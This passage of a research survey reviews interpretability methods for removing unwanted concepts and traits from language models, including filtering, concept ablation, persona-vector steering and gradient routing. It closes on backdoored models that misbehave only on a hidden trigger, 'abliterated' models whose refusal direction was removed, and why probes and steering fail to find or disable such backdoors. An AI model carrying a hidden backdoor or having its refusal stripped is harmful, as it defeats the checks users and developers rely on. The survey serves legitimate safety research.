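1. Mark a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features fire on it at four or more standard deviations above their average strength.
2. Mark a token next to a medical one if at least one of the features is active on it at all, and repeat until no more tokens qualify.

The second step is meant to catch phrases such as "insert the catheter". Suppose "catheter" strongly activates two features, while "insert" and "the" each weakly activate one. The first step marks only "catheter". The second step adds "the", and on the next pass it adds "insert" because the neighbouring word is now marked as medical.

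Requiring two features in the first step guards against features that are too broad or badly described. One of the 600 features responds to research on a single drug, Galafold, but another responds to health information in general and may also fire on biochemistry, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. They set the thresholds mostly by looking at the results.

They did not use the SAE to label the whole training collection, because running Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, over that much text would have taken more computation than training their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training one of the same size. Other researchers had also found that SAEs are less accurate classifiers than simple probes.

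Rathi and Radford instead labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a classifier. The classifier uses a probe on the combined activity of two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. A version with 122 million parameters in total reached an F1 score of 0.88 on web text, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

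The SAE helped, but it wasn't essential. Rathi and Radford also had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on SAE-based labels. Filters built with them were also slightly worse, and the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data. These coarser labels may be the only option for a subject that a small model's SAE has few features for.

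### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Filtering training data can't help when every training example contains the unwanted pattern. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but all the nurses in the data are women and all the professors are men. The model could get every example right by detecting gender. Removing the examples that link gender to profession would leave nothing to train on.

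*Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes switching off the SAE features for an unwanted concept while the model trains. The model then can't reduce its error by using those features, so training strengthens other cues. The paper tests this on a gender-bias task with a misleading correlation in the data, and on one where models must learn to attend to the intended multiple-choice questions and ignore others. The models learned the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases, far more often than when the researchers switched off random features.

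Helena Casademunt and colleagues developed the idea into concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) later in 2025. They applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. CAFT removes all activity along the directions that represent a concept. For a single direction d of length 1, the edit is

x' = x − (d · x) d

This removes more than SAE ablation does, because it also removes other features' contributions along d. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ablating the pathogen feature left the activity at (3, 4). CAFT would leave it at (0, 4), and the reading along the vaccine direction would fall to 3.2, below the vaccine feature's true strength of 5. The edit applies both when the model makes predictions and when training calculates how to change the weights. The developer removes the edit after training, so the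 finished model runs normally.

CAFT did less well in an independent comparison. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with several alternatives on nine training tasks they had built, in which the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one task, the model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. One of the alternatives was inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Averaged over the nine tasks, inoculation prompting offered a better trade-off than CAFT between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. The results varied widely between tasks, so CAFT may still be the better choice for some of them.

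### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting has a counterpart that works on a model's internal activity. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in a 2025 project with Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) or a tendency to invent facts. Like many steering directions, it is the difference between the model's average activity with the trait and without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

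A developer can subtract the vector for a trait from a finished model to suppress that trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector can leave less of the trait for the weights to learn. Suppose the training data shows sycophancy at a strength of 5, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If the developer adds 5 units of the sycophancy vector, the model already matches the sycophancy in the data, so training should change the weights little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the model returns to about 0. If the developer added only 3 units, the weights would learn the remaining 2.

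Real models follow this only roughly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or invented facts. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest steering, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded.

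| Trait | Model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Invented facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Invented facts | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Invented facts | Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

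Steering removed most of the sycophancy in Llama but only a little of the tendency to invent facts. It had a far larger effect on whether the models refused harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to change. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on invented facts had weakened refusal, and that steering partly prevented this. Developers can't count on this welcome side effect, because sycophancy steering made Llama slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests on HarmBench. On another safety test, it raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%.

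Chen and Arditi recommended steering during training because it preserved MMLU scores, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that general knowledge barely changed. Steering after training appeared to suppress the traits much better, bringing every trait score below 6%, though it also made Llama incoherent in the test on invented facts. But Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which had never been trained on the bad data, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of steering works better on a model whose training data teaches the trait.

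*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares steering during training with filtering. The researchers, at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, planted traits in the data they used to train Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote 5% of the SFT responses to show a trait, and created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the DPO data. In one test the trait was mentioning goblins, and the trained model mentioned them in about half its answers to benchmark questions. Other tests used cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict.

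Steering towards the trait, inoculation prompting and token filtering all reduced the planted traits. Token filtering was the least reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, probably because dropping a few words doesn't make a cheerful answer neutral. Filtering whole examples would have solved the problem completely because the researchers knew which ones they had altered, but developers rarely have this information. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that filtering also discards wanted behaviour when it occurs in the same examples as unwanted behaviour, and may leave very little clean data.

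Preventative steering also worked on some traits that prompts can't bring out. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in an unfamiliar cipher, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned. Preventative steering succeeded, and it also kept a safety-trained model from learning hate speech. But it didn't stop a model that had no instruction training from learning sycophancy.

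### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Persona vectors can also help find the data responsible for a trait. If a training response moves the model's activity far along the trait's direction, training on it will probably strengthen the trait. Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) extended this method to other behaviours and to preference data.

They studied Olmo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After SFT, it refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied if the request also included an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. For 150 such prompts, the researchers fed both models' replies through the SFT model. They averaged the difference in activity to get a vector b for the change in behaviour. For each pair in the DPO data, they also subtracted the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the preferred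 one, which gave a vector p. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (b · p) / (‖b‖ ‖p‖)

A score near 1 means preferring one reply over the other pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused it.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful replies by 63%, with no loss in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut harmful replies by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Ranking the data by a language model's toxicity ratings worked less well at this scale, but better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. A drawback of the method is that the developer must first train a model that shows the behaviour,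 then find the responsible data and train again.

### Confining a capability to removable parameters

All these methods depend on finding a concept inside a model that nobody designed to be easy to read. Gradient routing instead fixes in advance where the model will store the concept. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error. A developer using gradient routing blocks parts of this gradient according to the example's label, so that examples with certain labels change only chosen parts of the model.

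Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Gradient Routing* that controlling where gradients flow during training can create a feature at a chosen place in a model. They trained a 303-million-parameter model normally, except that when the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in most layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well as California, although the researchers had routed only "California". Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

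Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related material. They suggest that the labelled examples build useful features in the chosen region, and that these features then help the model predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error to correct on that text, so the model doesn't learn the same features elsewhere. If this is right, routing should cope with missing labels better than filtering, because any document a filter misses can change the whole model.

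Researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to handle stories about trees and forests. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

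The same trade-off was severe in a larger test on virology. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 dimensions in each of eight layers. Deleting those dimensions raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The removal became selective only after they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. After further training on two virology examples, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

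Routing can also separate tendencies, at least in a very simple setting. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The researchers could see which one the agent had reached in some episodes but not others. They used the episodes they could see to train a separate module for each goal, then kept only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of the squares, this method did about as well as the other methods with six times as many. Language models have no such neat division between two goals, so this result is little evidence that routing would work on blackmail or sycophancy.

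*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM) to reduce the damage. SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the forget domain and treats each example according to its label.

| Label | When the model makes a prediction | When training updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All parameters work | Only the reserved parameters change |
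| Retain domain | The reserved parameters are zero | Only the other parameters change |
| Uncertain | All parameters work | All parameters can change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rule for the retain domain trains the model to work without them, so deleting them does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it the model still learned after they deleted the reserved parameters. When 20% of the Spanish had no label, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up no better at Spanish than an ordinary model that had read 965,000:

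leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage, because the model would train on it normally. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of absorption too, since unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did.

The next experiment used Wikipedia, where the errors come from real labels. It compared SGTM with two filters on 254-million-parameter models. The weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier put under biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss on general subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The strict filter also made the model worse at medicine and chemistry, while SGTM preserved more of that knowledge.

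SGTM was not clearly more durable than filtering, though. The team fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps for both SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter and only 50 for RMU.

The main objection to these methods is that they make the whole model worse. In a comment on an online forum, Jack Sanderson argues that leading companies would choose filtering because they care about performance, and gradient routing makes a model forget more but raises its loss on everything else. Sanderson thinks the main advantage of gradient routing is that it is feasible, because a developer can use it with only partial labels.

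SGTM weakens this objection without removing it. On Wikipedia, it worsened performance on general subjects by as much as wasting 5% to 6% of the training computation would have. Both filtered models ended up slightly better on general subjects than the unfiltered one, because they spent the whole training run on the remaining text. A developer with accurate labels therefore has little reason to accept SGTM's penalty, but one with poor labels might, especially if it also wants a second model with the dangerous knowledge for vetted users, since a single training run produces both. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for a useful test on WMDP, so this work doesn't show whether the method would remove dangerous abilities from a large model.

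### Predicting what preference data will teach

Filtering and gradient routing both require a developer to know in advance what to remove. Preference data often teaches a model things that no one thought to look for, because it shows only which of two replies is better, not why. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes how to use features to find them before training. The researchers tested the method mainly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo 3.

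The researchers first trained an SAE on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through SFT but not DPO. They ran both replies in every pair through the model and recorded which features fired. SAEs tend to split one concept into many narrow features, so the researchers grouped features that often fired together. They also grouped pairs whose replies involved similar concepts, whichever reply contained them.

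For each concept and group of pairs, they measured how much more often the concept's features appeared in the preferred reply than in the rejected one. They then compared this with the rest of the data:

predicted push = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

Suppose a concept has one feature, which fires when a reply goes along with a fictional excuse. In a group of 100 requests about crime, the feature fires only in the preferred reply for 60 of them and only in the rejected reply for 20. The difference within the group is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. If the difference elsewhere is 0.1, the predicted push is 0.3, and DPO should make the model accept such excuses more often. Subtracting the difference elsewhere matters because preferred replies tend to be longer, so many features fire more often in them for reasons unrelated to the subject.

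Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by running DPO and measuring how the features in the model's own replies changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between concepts (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of those prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data (roughly 260 pairs), so their effects were harder to detect. The check used prompts from Dolci, and the predictions might be less accurate for user requests that look different.

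The method found several problems in Dolci:

- Some preferred replies complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, while the rejected replies refused. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests more often.
- The model learned to add links when users asked about sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented.
- It began to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, although its overall sycophancy hardly changed.
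- It became more willing to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

A conventional test might have caught the first problem, but hardly anyone would write a test for the last. According to Ai2, the researchers could trace the harmful compliance to individual pairs because Dolci, the intermediate models and the training recipes are public.

Finding a problem turned out to be easier than repairing it. The most successful repair for harmful compliance was reward shaping, which changes how much training rewards a reply:

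r' = r − λs

The corrected reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the reply shows an unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 2, while a plain reply has a reward of 2 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 1, the flattering reply's reward falls to 1, so training favours the plain one. The developer can also reverse the sign of the correction to reward a concept, which filtering can't do.

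Across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones. It also kept much of the improvement in general ability that DPO produced. Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits but gave no consistent benefit here.

Steering also did worse than expected. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the model on the preferred replies to amplify refusal, training weakened the effect of the refusal direction, apparently by compensating for the intervention. Steering on the rejected replies, where the data was training the model not to refuse, worked better. The effectiveness of preventative steering may therefore depend on where in the data a developer applies it, as well as on the vector.

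The researchers had less success with the narrower problems. Their best method reduced invented links, but the model still produced more of them than it had before DPO. The average reductions in physics flattery and the strange fan fiction were too small to be statistically reliable. Bhalla and colleagues think such behaviours are hard to separate from broader ones, such as flattery in general or a willingness to write fan fiction. They had removed fan-fiction pairs from the DPO data by searching for telltale patterns, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of the same stories in the SFT data, which the model had already learned from.

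## Can an unwanted behaviour be isolated in a few features?

Switching off features works well only if the behaviour depends on a small set of units inside the model, researchers can find those units, and the units do little else. These units might be SAE features, directions computed in some other way, or single neurons. Goodfire's researchers, for example, struggled to stop a model from flattering people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, probably because the habit overlaps with flattery in general.

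### One concept, several features

The number of features behind a behaviour depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a concept with one feature in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three. One of the three fired mainly on the digits, another on the letters, and the third on base64 that encoded readable text. Switching off only the digits feature would leave most of the concept in place.

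Researchers can suppress the family of split features together if they find all of them. Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a concept's main feature losing part of the concept to other features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for viruses and another for smallpox. Every text about smallpox is also about a virus, so the SAE can activate fewer features by using only the smallpox feature on those texts. The virus feature would still have a sensible description, but it would be inactive on smallpox, one of the viruses a developer worries about most. Training the SAE on more text did not consistently reduce absorption.

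### The text an SAE learns from

An SAE can also lack a good feature for a behaviour that the model clearly has. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on refusal. Other researchers had already found a direction for refusal, and Kissane's team computed it for a small Qwen chat model by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones, using 64 pairs. The team then trained two SAEs on the same layer of the model, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens.

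Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction from as few features as possible. With the web-text SAE, they needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. That chat feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest feature in the web-text SAE often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent any mention of harm. They think the web-text SAE lacks a comparable feature because harmful requests are rare in web text, and an SAE with a limited dictionary won't learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training data.

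They then removed each feature's direction from every layer and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. This is good evidence that one feature can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the feature does little else, because the researchers only read some of the model's answers to check that it still worked and did not measure its general abilities. They also studied only one model, with half a billion parameters, and trained only one SAE on each dataset.

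Developers often use public SAEs trained on general web text. If such an SAE has no good feature for the behaviour they want to remove, the model may still represent the concept, and they may need to train another SAE on more relevant text. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data produced more features on that subject.

### Training the same SAE twice

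Two SAEs trained on the same model often find substantially different sets of features. In an earlier study of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the SAE from a different random starting point. This is evidence against the idea that features are parts of the model that exist independently of the SAE, because different SAEs should then find mostly the same ones.

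Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training text, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a close match in the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less text reconstructed the model's activity almost as well. A good reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that the same features would appear again. Of the eight tests they ran, unlearning was the most sensitive to the SAE's setup, so a removal result with one SAE may not carry over to another.

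The disagreement between SAEs may be less serious than it looks. Other researchers have found that unstable features carry little of the information the model uses, and that groups of them cover much the same space in each run. If the SAEs are dividing the same space into different features, suppressing a whole group of related features should have similar effects with either SAE, while suppressing one feature might not.

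Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by apparent importance, measured by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild such a large signal in many ways. Suppose the activity is (10, 0), where the first number measures the dominant direction. One feature along (1, 0) at strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, also rebuild it exactly, because their second numbers cancel. Setting the first of these to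 zero leaves (5, −3.75). The loss may then rise sharply because the edit removed this cancellation, even if neither feature represents a concept. In four models, the part of the edit outside the dominant direction accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage.

Delisle and Tan also remedied the problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising large feature strengths, as Bricken and colleagues had done, also largely prevented the problem, but many newer SAEs lack this penalty and limit only the number of active features.

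This does not undermine most of the removal experiments. Many of them used Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the top 50 features recurred without correction, and features were usually chosen by the text they fired on. It gives more reason to doubt studies that rank features by how much damage ablating them does, especially in GPT-2, Qwen or Pythia models. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the correction.

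### What the SAE leaves out

The same large values can hide how much an SAE misses. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variation in the model's activity, but almost all of that variation lay along the dominant direction, which was easy to rebuild. The SAEs missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Across the models tested, the missing share ranged from 12% to 33%.

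Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that passing a model's activity through one of the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Ablation avoids that damage by leaving the missing part in place, but any of the unwanted concept in that part stays too. An edit could switch off every relevant feature in the dictionary and still leave enough of the concept for later layers to use. Feature descriptions don't cover the missing part, so the developer has to test the edited model's behaviour.

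### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

Even an imperfect SAE would be useful if it worked better than the alternatives. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The SAEs did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

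Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after comparing SAEs with strong baselines. SAEs at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

These studies mostly tested detection. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, also tested steering, with hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. For steering, prompting the model to include a concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was a simple difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

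AxBench tested how well a method could add a concept to an answer, which is different from removing dangerous knowledge. Prompting can get a model to write about bridges, for example, but can't make it forget virology. Several SAE methods have matched or beaten RMU on removal, so SAEs can be useful for editing, though these results don't show that SAEs identify concepts better than probes do.

Steering may also have worked poorly because a feature that fires on a concept won't necessarily make the model write about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose single neurons both by what made them fire and by what they added to the output, and these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

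SAEs still have one practical advantage over probes, because nobody has to choose a concept to look for in advance. A probe for a strange kind of fan fiction would be easy to train, but only for someone who already suspected that the model had learned to write it.

An interpretable feature is still weak evidence that the model uses the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. SAEs and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare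 their findings with specific alternatives, such as the effect of a random direction.

### One direction with four effects

SAEs, steering and most other feature edits rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the model's activity, moving further along that direction strengthens the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026) tested the last two claims on ordinary language models in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

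In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths, α_1 to α_4. Adding v multiplied by each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing replies with a negative tone, and affected only that task. Changing the strength therefore changed which behaviour the model produced, not just its intensity.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose an edit adds s units of a direction, and two neurons in a later layer respond with

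A = ReLU(s − 1)

B = ReLU(s − 3)

Say the model writes gloomily when A − 3B is positive, cheerfully when it is negative, and in French when B is positive. At s = 2, A is 1 and B is 0, so the model writes gloomily in English. At s = 5, A is 4 and B is 2, so A − 3B is −2 and the model writes cheerfully in French. The direction is the same in both cases, but the later layers respond differently depending on its size.

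In Hewitt's other experiment, two vectors each steered the model well for their own task, but adding them together produced an unrelated third task instead of either one. Suppressing 20 or 50 features at once could likewise have effects that don't appear when each feature is tested alone.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural because Hewitt searched for them by optimisation, so they may not resemble the directions that SAEs or differences between averages would find. Hewitt replies that an average of activity in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by optimisation tend to steer better. The objection needs a definition of "natural" precise enough to rule out the counterexamples.

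The objection still has some force, because the experiments prove that such directions exist in common models but not how often an SAE would find one. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. The result is most relevant to strong steering and large negative clamps. When Farrell and colleagues clamped an SAE feature at −20, they relied on later layers to respond sensibly to a negative strength, which an SAE never produces in normal use. Ablation is a smaller edit, so it may be safer.

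A model's description of its own tendencies and its actual behaviour may depend on different directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine ways of computing steering vectors to steer four open models as they answered questionnaires about risk or performed tasks that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the models' answers about risk were largely separate from those that changed their choices. If a developer suppressed a "recklessness" direction and then checked the result with a questionnaire, the model could describe itself as cautious but still take risks.

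### Going back to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons were a better choice than most people had thought. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the best-known examples of neurons that mix concepts came from flaws in early image models and weak tools for studying them, not from superposition.

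A neuron would be a convenient unit to edit. It is already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, and it can't disappear when someone repeats the analysis. Its effect is also simple, because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, at varying strength.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the stream as well as what makes them fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

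One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the name "John", which is part of the name of the program John the Ripper and is also the name of the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on what makes it fire, doesn't mention the name.

The 1% figure means that a neuron rarely serves two unrelated functions at once, but it may still serve different functions at different times. Switching off the John neuron to make a model forget the password cracker could also affect its answers about the Bible. The finding therefore favours edits that apply only in the relevant context over edits that remove a neuron altogether.

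Facts are harder still to isolate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could see how the model recalled it. But they are less useful for editing the model, because the same neurons probably help it recall other facts too.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied how much of a model is active at once, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages on which that neuron fired from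 random text with 95% accuracy.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published soon after, questioned how far this applies, arguing that the number of neurons matters as well as the percentage. It tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models.

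Both counts cover everything a model does with a token, including grammar, tone and subject matter, so they don't measure how many neurons one behaviour needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a set of about 100 neurons, rather than a single one, controls whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE features. If so, one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs no longer holds.

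Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Switching off a behaviour with an unknown trigger

In all these experiments, researchers could make the model show the behaviour they were studying. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so someone who doesn't know the trigger may never see it.

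*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a user could steer a backdoor away without knowing what set it off. The tests covered 16 models with backdoors, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The practical concern was modified models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. More than 9,000 models there have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. Most come from individuals, who could also have added a backdoor.

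Their direction came from a probe Anthropic had described in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The probe needs only six general questions and no examples of the trigger. In Anthropic's backdoored models, a clear signal in the middle layers showed whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. Anthropic warned that the signal might be so clear partly because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors.

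Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions. Strong steering can stop a backdoor from working simply by disrupting the model, and without the random directions for comparison, this could have looked like a success. No single edit switched off the backdoor across a family of models without damaging them. Multiple-choice tests could miss the damage, but it showed up in the models' written answers.

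A direction built from the trigger worked better. This suggests steering can weaken a backdoor if researchers have the right examples, but a user who knew the trigger could simply avoid it.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* started with a backdoored model's known bad behaviour and tried to find the trigger, which was always a meaningful condition such as the year being 2028. The researchers trained steering vectors to produce the behaviour, then compared the vectors with SAE features to guess the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a wider range of methods. Some could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor.

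The most promising results depend on having an earlier copy of the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and finds the directions in which they changed most. Unusual activity along those directions can reveal a new behaviour without any examples of it. The method stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. It would be harder to use on an abliterated model, because removing refusal also changes the weights and the largest changes might have nothing to do with a backdoor.

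### Which behaviours researchers have isolated

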